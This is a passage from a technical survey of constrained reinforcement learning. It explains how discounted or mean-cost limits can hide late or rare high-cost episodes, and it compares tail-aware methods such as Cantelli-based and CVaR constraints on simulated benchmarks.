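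Costs can also arrive late by chance. Suppose the agent in the noisy and quiet rooms example starts in the quiet room, where steps have zero cost, and leaves its current room with probability 0.001 per step. Every run then has a long-run average cost of 0.5. The expected discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$, multiplied by $1-\gamma$ to give a per-step value, is only 0.083. With a budget of 0.1 per step, the policy would satisfy the discounted constraint, but every run's long-run average cost would be five times the budget.

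### When the two measures agree

For a fixed policy and a finite number of states, the rescaled discounted cost does approach the long-run average as the discount approaches 1. Zhang and Ross use a classic result from 1962 by the statistician David Blackwell, which gives the size of the gap. If $V_\gamma(s)$ is the expected discounted cost from state $s$, and $\rho$ is the long-run average, then for $\gamma$ close to 1

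$$(1-\gamma)\,V_\gamma(s) \approx \rho + (1-\gamma)\,b(s) .$$

The bias $b(s)$ is the total amount by which costs exceed or fall short of the average before the run settles. In the 500-step example it is −500. At a discount of 0.9999 the formula gives 0.95, and the exact value is 0.951. At 0.99 it gives −4, which is impossible for a cost that is never negative, because the approximation needs a horizon much longer than the delay. (If the policy has several regimes, $\rho$ is the average over them, so even a discount very close to 1 enforces only the expected constraint.)

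Blackwell's limit doesn't justify using a fixed discount such as 0.99. It holds the policy fixed and raises the discount, whereas training holds the discount fixed and searches over policies, some of which may delay their costs beyond any horizon the designer had in mind. Raising the discount to 0.999 preserves about 61% of the weight of a cost delayed by 500 steps, but a cost delayed by 5,000 steps keeps only about 0.7%, the same as a 500-step delay at 0.99.

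A related theorem says that once the discount is close enough to 1, any policy that maximises discounted reward also maximises average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) cites it as a reason to use discounted algorithms in tasks that never end. How close the discount must be depends on the environment's unknown dynamics, and *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds that most discounted algorithms become unstable as the discount nears 1. The theorem also covers only problems without constraints. Enforcing a budget requires an accurate value for the cost, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) warns that a bound on discounted cost may not enforce the same bound on the long-run average.

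It is common to train on discounted returns and test on long-run performance. *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints* (2026) studies how to share a limited resource among processes that keep changing. Its experiments use a discount of 0.99 in training, then measure long-run reward and constraint violation over 10,000 steps. The test is 100 times as long as the effective training horizon of 100 steps, so it could at least expose many of the late costs that training ignored.

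### Discounts whose horizon grows

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, asks when the two measures agree on a single stream of rewards, with almost no assumptions about the environment. The results carry over to costs. Let $w_k$ be the weight on step $k$, with weights that never increase and have a finite sum. The discounted value from step $k$ onward is

$$V_k = \frac{\sum_{i\ge k} w_i c_i}{\sum_{i\ge k} w_i} ,$$

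and the horizon at step $k$ is the sum of the remaining weights divided by $w_k$. For ordinary discounting this is $1/(1-\gamma)$ at every step. Other weights give a horizon that lengthens as the agent gets older.

| Weight on step $k$ | Horizon at step $k$ | If the long-run average exists, does $V_k$ settle? | If $V_k$ settles, does the long-run average exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $\gamma^k$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Not always | Yes |
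| $1/(k(k+1))$ | $k+1$ | Yes | Yes |
| $1/(k \ln^2 k)$ | About $k \ln k$ | Yes | Not always |

Hutter proves that if the long-run average and $V_k$ both converge, they have the same limit. If the horizon grows at least in proportion to $k$, convergence of the average guarantees that $V_k$ converges. If the horizon grows no faster than in proportion to $k$, convergence of $V_k$ guarantees that the average converges. One of Hutter's examples has a cost of 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for three, 0 for four, and so on. The average converges to 0.5, but with a fixed discount, $V_k$ keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1 because the blocks eventually become much longer than the horizon.

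In the top row of the table, a settled $V_k$ guarantees the right average because Hutter's limit uses the discounted cost measured afresh from later and later steps. This does not vindicate a discount of 0.99 in a constraint that applies only at the start. In the 500-step example, the rescaled cost is 0.0066 from the start and 1 from step 500 onward, and only the second figure matches the long-run average. A constraint that applies only at the start uses the first figure. This policy would violate Gan and Mandal's constraint, which also applies at step 500.

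The long-run average has the opposite weakness, because it gives no weight to early costs. An agent could cause 10,000 collisions in its first 10,000 steps and still have an average of 0 if it caused none afterwards. Hutter warns of a similar problem with rewards. An agent that optimizes only for the infinite future will wait forever to collect a one-time reward that grows slightly the longer it waits. For a robot with a working life of a few hundred steps, a discounted cost or an episode total is probably the better measure.

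### Paying once or paying forever

Discounting can also make an agent avoid a short-lived cost that would end a permanent one. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi et al., 2026) gives an example with six states in a row, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts at 0 and moves one state up or down at each step, except that moving down from 0 leaves it there. A step from state $x$ costs $x+1$, and costs stop once the agent reaches state 5. Going straight to state 5 costs $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$ in total, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever.

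With a discount of 0.9, staying at 0 has a discounted cost of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The route to the goal costs

$$1 + 0.9\times 2 + 0.9^2\times 3 + 0.9^3\times 4 + 0.9^4\times 5 \approx 11.4 ,$$

so the agent that minimises discounted cost never leaves. This remains true up to a discount of about 0.916. At 0.99 the agent does go to the goal, but a larger entry price would bring the problem back: paying 1 at every step forever has a discounted cost of 100, so the agent would rather do that than pay 101 once. Georgiev and colleagues prove that whenever a goal is reachable but the agent could also follow a cycle, some choice of costs and discount makes it optimal to miss the goal. They recommend measuring cost in real units such as time or energy and letting the task end at the goal.

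### Tests of fixed length

A short test can miss late costs even without discounting. In the first example, a 500-step test records no cost, a 1,000-step test gives an average of 0.5, and a 10,000-step test gives 0.95. The shortfall is $500/T$ for a test of $T$ steps and roughly $500(1-\gamma)$ for a discount close to 1, so a test of length $T$ misses about as much as a discount with horizon $T$.

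Running more tests of the same length doesn't fix this. In the two-room example, a 1,000-step test gives an expected cost of 0.28 per step instead of 0.5. About 37% of the runs never leave the quiet room and record no cost.

Zhang and Ross show how much the length of test runs can matter. They trained simulated robots to run, and compared trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard discounted algorithm, with a version that maximises average reward. On Humanoid, their hardest task, the average-reward version scored 50.1% higher than TRPO with its best discount when test runs lasted at most 1,000 steps, and 913% higher when they lasted at most 10,000. The best discount for TRPO on this task was 0.95, a horizon of 20 steps. Over ten random seeds, the average-reward agent completed all 10,000 steps every time, whereas the discounted agent fell after a median of 452.5 steps and never got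 past 4,806. On its best seed, the discounted agent ran faster than the average-reward agent at first. The shorter test showed many of the falls but missed most of the difference in score, because it stopped counting the average-reward agent's reward at 1,000 steps.

### Limiting each update by how fast the chain mixes

The obvious alternative, training directly on the long-run average, is difficult for algorithms like TRPO. These algorithms improve a policy through many small updates, using data from the old policy to predict how the new one will perform, and they need a bound on the error in that prediction.

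The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$, which is the extra cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ once and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. Let $D$ be the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest size, over all states, of the mean advantage under the new policy. The discounted bound, rescaled to a per-step cost, is

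$$\text{increase in cost} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[A_c] + \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\, D .$$

The factor $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 198 at a discount of 0.99 and 1,998 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the discount approaches 1. If costs lie between 0 and 1, the average cost can't rise by more than 1, so the bound soon becomes uninformative. Zhang and Ross likewise prove that the guaranteed improvement in reward falls to minus infinity as the discount approaches 1. The bound has to allow for one changed action causing harm throughout the effective horizon, which is infinite in the average setting.

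In most systems, though, the effect of one action fades. Zhang and Ross therefore replace the horizon with a measure of how quickly that happens. Kemeny's constant, $\kappa$, is the mean number of steps the agent takes to reach a state drawn at random in proportion to the time it spends in each. It is the same from every starting state. For the delivery robot that moves between a clear and a crowded corridor, $\kappa$ is 3.5. For the agent that changes rooms once in a thousand steps, it is 501. The new bound is

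$$\text{increase in average cost} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\bar A_c] + 2(\kappa^*-1)\,\bar\varepsilon\, D ,$$

where the bars mark average-cost versions of the same quantities and $\kappa^*$ is the largest value of $\kappa$ for any policy. A slow chain calls for smaller updates, because a slight change in the policy can greatly change where the agent spends its time. The bound assumes that every policy can get from any state to any other. An appendix extends it to policies with one regime and some transient states, but it doesn't cover several regimes.

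The resulting algorithm, average-reward TRPO, runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and calculates the mean reward, $\hat\rho$. A neural network learns to estimate the bias $\bar V(s)$. The advantage of each action is then

$$r_t - \hat\rho + \bar V(s_{t+1}) - \bar V(s_t) ,$$

and the algorithm moves the policy towards actions with high advantages, within a limit $\delta$ on how far it can move. In the running tasks, a robot that falls pays a penalty of 100 and carries on from a random starting position, so that training never treats a fall as the end.

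Zhang and Ross also adapt constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a discounted algorithm that adds a cost limit to each update. If the predicted average cost of the new policy is within the budget, they show that its true average cost is at most

$$d + (\kappa^*-1)\,\bar\varepsilon\,\sqrt{2\delta} .$$

This contradicted an earlier claim that such methods could not handle average costs. They tested the algorithm, ACPO, with an average speed limit of 2.0 and reported that it learned to run well within the limit.

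### ACPO and its evidence

Agnihotri and colleagues use the same acronym for their own algorithm, average-constrained policy optimisation. They describe it as the first practical algorithm of its kind, but this overlooks that appendix. Its updates have the same basic form. Agnihotri and colleagues add a guarantee for a policy that is already over budget, and a recovery step for when no permitted update meets the limit. The guarantee bounds the violation, and the bound grows with the present overshoot. The recovery step lowers the cost and can also lower the reward, on the reasoning that in their tasks less reward brings less cost.

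*ACPO* replaces $\kappa^*-1$ with a smaller factor based on the square root of a mixing time and describes the resulting guarantee as tighter, but the two-room example shows that the guarantee can't hold as written. Suppose the agent can try to stay or try to leave, and each attempt fails with probability 0.001. An agent that always tries to stay spends half its time in each room. If it instead tries to leave the quiet room once in a thousand steps, its share of time in the noisy room rises to about 67%, a shift of 0.17. The policy changes by 0.001 in one room and not at all in the other, so $D = 0.0005$. Zhang and Ross's factor of 500 allows a shift of up to 0.25, while the factor in *ACPO* is about 22, which allows only 0.011. Restoring Kemeny's constant would probably repair the guarantee. The algorithm never calculates the factor, so the experiments don't depend on it.

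The experiments covered tasks in which simulated agents collect objects or move in a circle, and two traffic-control tasks, Grid and Bottleneck. Agnihotri and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 steps and repeated each experiment five times. Every 1,000 training steps, they tested the current policy on ten runs of 1,000 steps each. CPO and its variant PCPO used a discount factor of 0.999.

| Task | ACPO's average reward compared with CPO | Compared with PCPO |
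| --- | --- | --- |
| Point-Gather | 52.5% higher | 36.1% higher |
| Ant-Gather | 41.1% higher | 61.5% higher |

They report that these gains did not come with more constraint violation. On Grid and Bottleneck, ACPO exceeded the limit more often, though it still did better than the other methods.

CPO is the most informative comparison because it is the closest to ACPO apart from the discount, although their recovery steps also differ. The comparison with average-reward TRPO is less informative because Agnihotri and colleagues gave that algorithm a fixed penalty weight, chosen by trial and error, instead of an adjustable multiplier. The test runs lasted 1,000 steps, exactly the effective horizon of the discounted methods, so the results show that ACPO worked better over that length but not how any of the policies would behave over 10,000 steps.

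These results are from 2024, and *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the percentages for Point-Gather without replicating the experiment. In theoretical work, discounting is still used as a computational tool. Wei and colleagues find their policies by solving a series of discounted problems and then prove that the guarantees transfer to the long-run average, whereas a designer who simply picks a discount factor of 0.99 has no such proof.

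## Costly episodes behind a compliant mean

An agent that works in episodes can't remain in a high-cost regime forever, because the environment resets after each one. In this setting the budget usually applies to an episode's total cost, and a designer who sets it at 25 presumably wants most episodes to cost 25 or less. A limit on the mean doesn't ensure this. A policy that costs 26 in 96% of its episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean of 24.96, so it satisfies the constraint even though almost every episode exceeds the budget.

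### What a limit on the mean rules out

If the costly episodes cost 25.01 instead of 26, they could make up 99.9% of the total. A mean within budget therefore puts no useful limit on how many episodes go slightly over. It does limit how many go over by a large factor. When costs can't be negative, the episodes that cost at least $k$ times the budget add at least $kd$, multiplied by their share, to the mean. This gives Markov's inequality. If $C$ is the cost of an episode and its mean is within the budget $d$, then

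$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge kd) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{kd} \;\le\; \frac{1}{k} .$$

With a budget of 25 on mean cost, at most half of the episodes can have a cost of 50 or more, and at most a tenth can have a cost of 250 or more. A policy within these limits can still do a lot of harm. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 95% of episodes and a cost of $L$ in the rest. This policy meets the constraint whenever $0.05L$ is within budget, so with a budget of 25, $L$ can be as high as 500.

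A designer can also use Markov's inequality to choose a limit on the mean. Keeping the mean at or below 2.5 guarantees that at most 10% of episodes reach a cost of 25. Wachi and colleagues proved a special case, a bound on visits to unsafe states, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a training constraint on the same reasoning. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a target set this way can reject acceptable policies. A policy that has a cost of 500 in 1% of episodes and zero in the rest meets the 10% requirement, but its mean is 5, twice the target.

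Without such a margin, frequent violations are a normal result of training. In most tasks an agent can earn more reward by accepting more cost, and the multiplier falls whenever the mean cost is below the limit, so training tends to bring the mean up to the limit. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in three tasks modelled on a serving robot. They used PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm. The mean cost stayed around the limit of 15, as intended, but about 35% of episodes exceeded it.

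### How often and how far

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives an example in which 90 of 100 episodes have zero cost and the other 10 have a cost of 100 each. The mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. A Lagrange multiplier updated on the mean cost would fall for this policy, so training would push the policy toward higher cost.

Two measures expose the problem. The violation rate, the share of episodes over budget, is 10%. The other is CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

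$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\, du ,$$

where $F^{-1}(u)$ is the smallest cost that at least a share $u$ of episodes stay at or below. With 100 test episodes and $\alpha = 0.1$, this is just the mean of the ten most costly, which here is 100.

| | 96% of episodes cost 26 | 10% of episodes cost 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cost | 24.96 | 10 |
| Violation rate | 96% | 10% |
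| CVaR of the worst tenth | 26 | 100 |
| Excess cost | 0.96 | 7.5 |

The first policy looks much worse by violation rate, while the second looks worse by CVaR. Excess cost is the average overshoot across all episodes, with compliant episodes counted as zero. It equals the violation rate multiplied by the average overshoot of the episodes that violate, so very different policies can have the same value. In one task in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two methods both had an excess cost of about 2.2, although one went over budget about half as often and by about twice as much.

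The measure that matters more depends on who bears the cost. Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer setting a premium needs CVaR, whereas a company developing self-driving cars needs to limit the probability of an accident. A limit on CVaR is the stricter requirement. If the worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of no more than 25, then at most a tenth of all episodes can exceed 25. But a violation rate of 10% does little to limit CVaR, since the violating episodes could cost 1,000 each.

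### Adding the variance

Markov's inequality uses only the mean. Cantelli's inequality also uses the variance, $\sigma^2$. If the mean $\mu$ is below the budget,

$$\mathbb{P}(C \ge d) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2} .$$

The policy with ten episodes at 100 has a variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 100^2 = 900$, and $(25-10)^2$ is 225. Cantelli's bound is therefore $900/1125$, or 80%, when the true violation rate is 10%. Markov's inequality gives a tighter bound of $10/25$, or 40%, because it requires costs to be non-negative and Cantelli's doesn't. For non-negative costs, Cantelli's bound is tighter only when the variance is below $\mu(d-\mu)$, which is 150 in this example. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, Cantelli's bound would be 1.7%.

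Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, turn the inequality into a constraint for training. The designer sets a limit $d$ and the largest acceptable violation rate, $\varepsilon$. If Cantelli's bound is at most $\varepsilon$, the violation rate must be too. Rearranged, this becomes

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-1} \;\le\; d .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the mean plus seven standard deviations must be within the limit. About two would be enough if costs followed a normal distribution, but seven are needed to cover every distribution with the same mean and variance. The requirement is strict enough to also keep the CVaR of the worst 2% within the limit. The example with ten episodes at 100 is the worst case for its mean and variance, because with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the left-hand side is $10 + 3\times 30 = 100$, which equals its CVaR.

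The attraction of this approach is that every episode with some cost helps to estimate the mean and variance, while only two episodes in a hundred help to estimate the CVaR of the worst 2%. But the variance depends on the square of the episode total, which is not a sum of separate costs for each step. Tangri and Calliess get around this by tracking $y_t$, the cost so far in the episode. Without discounting,

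$$\Big(\sum_t c_t\Big)^2 = \sum_t \left(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t\,c_t\right) ,$$

so if the agent also observes $y_t$, the square becomes an ordinary sum of step costs. Their algorithm, Canary, then makes small updates in the manner of CPO. If no policy within reach is predicted to have a mean within the limit, Canary lowers the mean as far as it can. If the mean is within reach but the Cantelli requirement isn't, it gets as close to the requirement as possible. It increases reward only when both are within reach.

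The tests of Canary used three simulated tasks, with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and 30 random seeds. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs with limited energy. In PointGoal, a robot moves towards a target among hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The violation rates below are averages over the second half of training. CVaR-CPO is a version of CPO that limits CVaR, and PPO has no constraint.

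| Task | Method | Violation rate | Seeds at or below 2% | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | PPO | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | PPO | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

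Canary had the lowest violation rate in every task, though on PointGoal CVaR-CPO kept its violation rate within 2% on as many seeds. Tangri and Calliess also tried ordinary CPO with a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit, which constrains the violation rate directly. Its final violation rates were 3.0%, 6.0% and 4.1%. Canary's conservatism reduced its reward, which on EcoAnt was about two-thirds of CVaR-CPO's and 6% of the unconstrained agent's.

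Cantelli's inequality doesn't guarantee all of the low violation rates. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, none of the 60 training runs settled at a policy that met the Cantelli requirement of seven standard deviations between the mean cost and the limit. The median run had 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, which guarantees only that violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were lower because the actual cost distributions were not the worst case the inequality allows for.

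The cost distributions were also far from normal. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have underestimated the violation rate by a factor of about two million on EcoAnt and thirty thousand on PointGoal. This is a serious problem for methods that assume normal costs, such as the original version of worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC), which limits CVaR. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues, WCSAC failed to keep the violation rate to its target in two of the three tasks. Their method, which fits a more flexible curve to the upper end of the distribution, stayed close to the target in all three.

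In *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the designer specifies an acceptable distribution of episode costs, and the algorithm stops optimizing for reward whenever recent episodes deviate too far from it. The method avoids fitting the tail of the observed cost distribution because that distribution changes with every policy update. It treats every cost above the budget as equal to the budget, so it can detect when violations become more frequent, but not when they become larger.

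### The worst tenth on standard benchmarks

Among 175 policies trained with seven methods on five tasks, Hou and colleagues found 18 whose mean cost was within budget but whose most costly episode exceeded it. They tested each policy on 20 episodes, so the CVaR of the worst 5% was the cost of that single episode. They had designed the costs to include occasional spikes, but most combinations of method and task still didn't show this pattern.

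Tetteh and Fleming's study is more informative about the size of the tail. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robot tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, using its mean action at each step instead of sampling one. Each navigation episode had a new layout. They called a policy tail-safe if its ten most costly episodes averaged 25 or less.

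The first evaluation covered five standard algorithms that constrain expected cost. Three, SAC-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, add a multiplier to an existing algorithm. The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the cost limit into each update. The navigation tasks were PointGoal1 and the harder PointGoal2, where a robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards, and PointButton1, where it must press the right buttons. Not every algorithm was available for every task, and each of the nine results is an average over one to four training runs.

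None of the nine was tail-safe. The worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The mean was also over budget in every case except CPO on PointGoal1, so an ordinary safety check would have caught the problem in the other eight. The table compares CPO on PointGoal1 with some of the others, and with two results for PointPush1, a task from a later experiment. OQ-SAC is Tetteh and Fleming's own tail-aware method.

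| Method and task | Return | Mean cost | CVaR of the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| OQ-SAC, PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointPush1 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |

CPO is the only method in the table whose mean cost meets the limit on PointGoal1. But the worst tenth of its episodes have a higher average cost than the worst tenth of TRPO-Lagrangian's, even though TRPO-Lagrangian's overall mean is more than twice as high. The ten worst of CPO's 100 episodes contribute 13.9 of its mean cost of 19, and the other 90 average less than 6 each.

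For OQ-SAC on PointPush1, Tetteh and Fleming report an average cost in the worst tenth of episodes that is 10.2 times the overall mean, the largest ratio in the study. If costs are never negative, the true ratio can't exceed 10, because the worst tenth alone contributes a tenth of its average to the overall mean. The 10.2 comes from dividing rounded numbers. The unrounded ratio must be very close to 10, so nearly all the cost came from one episode in ten. A typical episode had almost no cost, and the mean of 20 is a poor guide to both typical and costly episodes.

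PointPush1 was one of four navigation tasks in the later experiment, which compared OQ-SAC with SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. Of the 12 navigation results, only the two in the table had a mean cost within budget, and again none was tail-safe.

### Where stricter constraints worked

Perhaps these methods failed because they weren't designed to control the tail, or because their constraints were too weak. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on PointGoal1 and PointButton1 with four families of stricter constraints, in 38 training runs with one seed each.

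Thirteen runs used feasibility gating, in which the agent learns to predict the states from which it can avoid violations. In most versions, it pursues reward only in states where it expects to avoid them. In four runs, the agent could observe its remaining budget, and a penalty replaced its reward once it had exceeded the budget. Twelve runs based the multiplier on the highest cost among the last ten training episodes, or on the mean of those ten costs plus a multiple of their standard deviation. The remaining nine also penalised the agent for the predicted worst outcomes of each action.

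Raising the penalty on cost made the agents in all four families give up the task, but it didn't make them safe. As the penalty grew, the return fell towards zero, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, where only the last two families were tested, this average stayed between 200 and 420.

At least part of the failure on PointGoal1 must come from the training, even if a good trade-off is impossible on these tasks. The hazards there don't move, so a robot that stood still outside them would receive no reward and incur no cost. It would be tail-safe, and no less useful than the policies whose return had collapsed.

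*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a maze where a short path to the goal has a lower average cost than a longer one, but a small chance of a cost far above the limit. The longer path has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that considers only the mean takes the short path, so its average cost stays within the limit while occasional episodes far exceed it. WCSAC should take the long path, but when the risk on the short path was rare enough, it took neither. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to cautious exploration, in which the agent overestimated the cost of the long path and tried it too rarely to correct the estimate. When they had the agent explore as though uncertain actions had higher rewards and lower costs than currently estimated, it found the long path.

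OQ-SAC adapts this remedy. It did no better than the other methods on dense-hazard navigation, but the results were quite different on four locomotion tasks, where a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
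| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed in three tasks. In Walker2d, it was tail-safe on four of five seeds, and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean, was tail-safe on every seed in Ant and Walker2d.

Controlling the tail in these tasks didn't require a special method. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, OQ-SAC remained tail-safe without optimistic exploration, and also when it penalised the mean predicted cost instead of the tail. Lowering the training budget also worked, at least with one seed. SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR of 0 on HalfCheetah with a budget of 10 and on Hopper with a budget of 5. By Markov's inequality, mean costs equal to those budgets could still have let up to 40% and 20% of episodes, respectively, reach a cost of 25. PPO-Lagrangian also became tail-safe on Hopper with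 a budget of 5, but none of the budgets tested made it tail-safe on HalfCheetah.

Tetteh and Fleming argue that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC kept 100% of HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes within budget, with median returns of over 2,900. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes had returns near zero. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but they made up only 7% of the test episodes.

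If the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of 25 or less, at least 90% of episodes must be within budget, so a tail-safe policy with a high return will almost always have many safe, high-return episodes. Using those episodes to explain the policy is therefore close to circular. The more interesting question is why some tasks allow them. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that in navigation the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing hazards also discourages it from doing the task. A running robot can avoid the cost by going a little slower.

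They examined this by changing the number of hazards in PointGoal1 while keeping OQ-SAC's settings the same.

| Hazards | Return | Violation rate | CVaR of the worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27.9 | 10% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 6% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 38% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 66% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 37% | 397.2 |

CVaR rose with the number of hazards, as suggested, except in the two-hazard run. That run had the lowest violation rate of the five but nearly three times the CVaR of the one-hazard run. Its six episodes over budget must have had an average cost between 177 and 194. The runs with four and sixteen hazards had almost the same violation rate, but CVaR was nearly five times as high with sixteen.

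Each setting was run with only one seed, so the odd result at two hazards and part of the trend could be due to chance. The main comparisons mostly use three seeds, and each CVaR figure for a single policy is based on ten episodes. That is enough to show that a tail of 204 is far over a budget of 25, but not to rank methods with similar tails. The contrast between task types is also hard to interpret. At least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task, but none did in any navigation task, so the cause could be the placement of the hazards or any other difference between the two types. The single-hazard run comes closest to separating these explanations, because it kept a full return with a tail only 1.6 times the budget. A heavier penalty on cost might have brought that tail within budget, but Tetteh and Fleming kept the penalty fixed.

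## Averaging over tasks and prompts

Most policies have to handle more than one kind of situation, and expected cost averages over these situations too. A policy can stay within a limit on expected cost by causing no harm in common, easy situations while often causing harm in a rare, hard one.

### One overall limit or one for each scenario

Suppose a policy meets scenario $z$ with probability $w_z$, and its expected cost there is $J_z$. An overall limit requires

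$$\sum_z w_z J_z \le d ,$$

whereas a per-scenario limit requires

$$J_z \le d \quad\text{for every } z .$$

If the other scenarios have zero expected cost, $J_z$ can rise to $d/w_z$ under the overall limit. With a 5% limit on the violation rate and five equally common scenarios, the policy can violate the constraint in a quarter of its runs in one of them. In a scenario that accounts for 5% of runs or fewer, it can violate the constraint every time. Chong and colleagues' lottery winners could squander their money for the same reason. The per-scenario limit contains no weights, so a change in the mix of scenarios doesn't affect it.

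*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag et al., 2026) compares the two limits in a wargame simulator. The policy makes one decision per mission, choosing a complete plan for an air strike. The cost is 1 if the mission loses a crewed aircraft, brings one back with too little fuel or enters closed airspace, and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the violation rate. The paper introduces the problem with two equally likely contexts, A and B, each with three options.

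| Option | Reward | Violation rate in A | Violation rate in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Stand down | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

If the 5% limit applies to the average violation rate, the best policy is to always choose the cautious plan. It earns a mean reward of 0.8 and has a violation rate of exactly 5%, but all the violations occur in B. If the limit applies to each context separately, a policy can comply by standing down half the time in B, which lowers its mean reward to 0.675. A still stricter rule allows only plans that violate the constraint at most 5% of the time in the current context. The policy must then always stand down in B, which lowers its mean reward to 0.55.

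Each method was trained in the simulator on five equally common scenarios, with 8,000 practice missions and three random seeds, and each policy was tested on 200 new missions per scenario. Four of the methods limited the average violation rate to 5%, and with three seeds each they gave 12 policies. When these policies used their most probable plan, two had average violation rates of 3.4% and 3.9%, within the limit. All of their violations occurred in one scenario, where their rates were 17.0% and 19.5%. If that scenario made up half of all missions, the first policy's average would rise to 8.5% without any change in its behaviour.

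An expected-cost constraint applies to the whole policy, including its less probable plans, so two policies out of 12 may understate the problem. When plans were drawn at random from each policy, seven of the 12 policies met the average limit, but four of those seven exceeded 5% in at least one scenario. This was partly because training was too short for these policies to settle, so they were still trying risky plans.

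Bagci and colleagues' method, HardNet-PPO, is designed to meet the violation limit in each scenario. It trains five predictors to estimate each plan's chance of a violation, and the policy may choose only plans for which all five estimates are 5% or less. Its violation rate was at most 3.0% in every scenario, and its mean reward was 0.574, compared with 0.581 for PPO-Lagrangian.

In two of the scenarios, though, HardNet-PPO found a safe and effective plan in only one of six attempts, and mostly stood down in the others. PPO without constraints succeeded in three of six, after a phase in which about two-thirds of its practice missions in the scenario violated a limit. HardNet-PPO can't go through such a phase, because it suspends risky exploration in a scenario for about 20 missions after each violation. A policy that always stands down has a perfect safety record, so the record doesn't show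 whether a safe plan exists that training failed to find.

### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model is the policy, each prompt is a new starting state, and each answer is a short episode scored at the end. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) made this a constrained problem by scoring helpfulness and harm separately.

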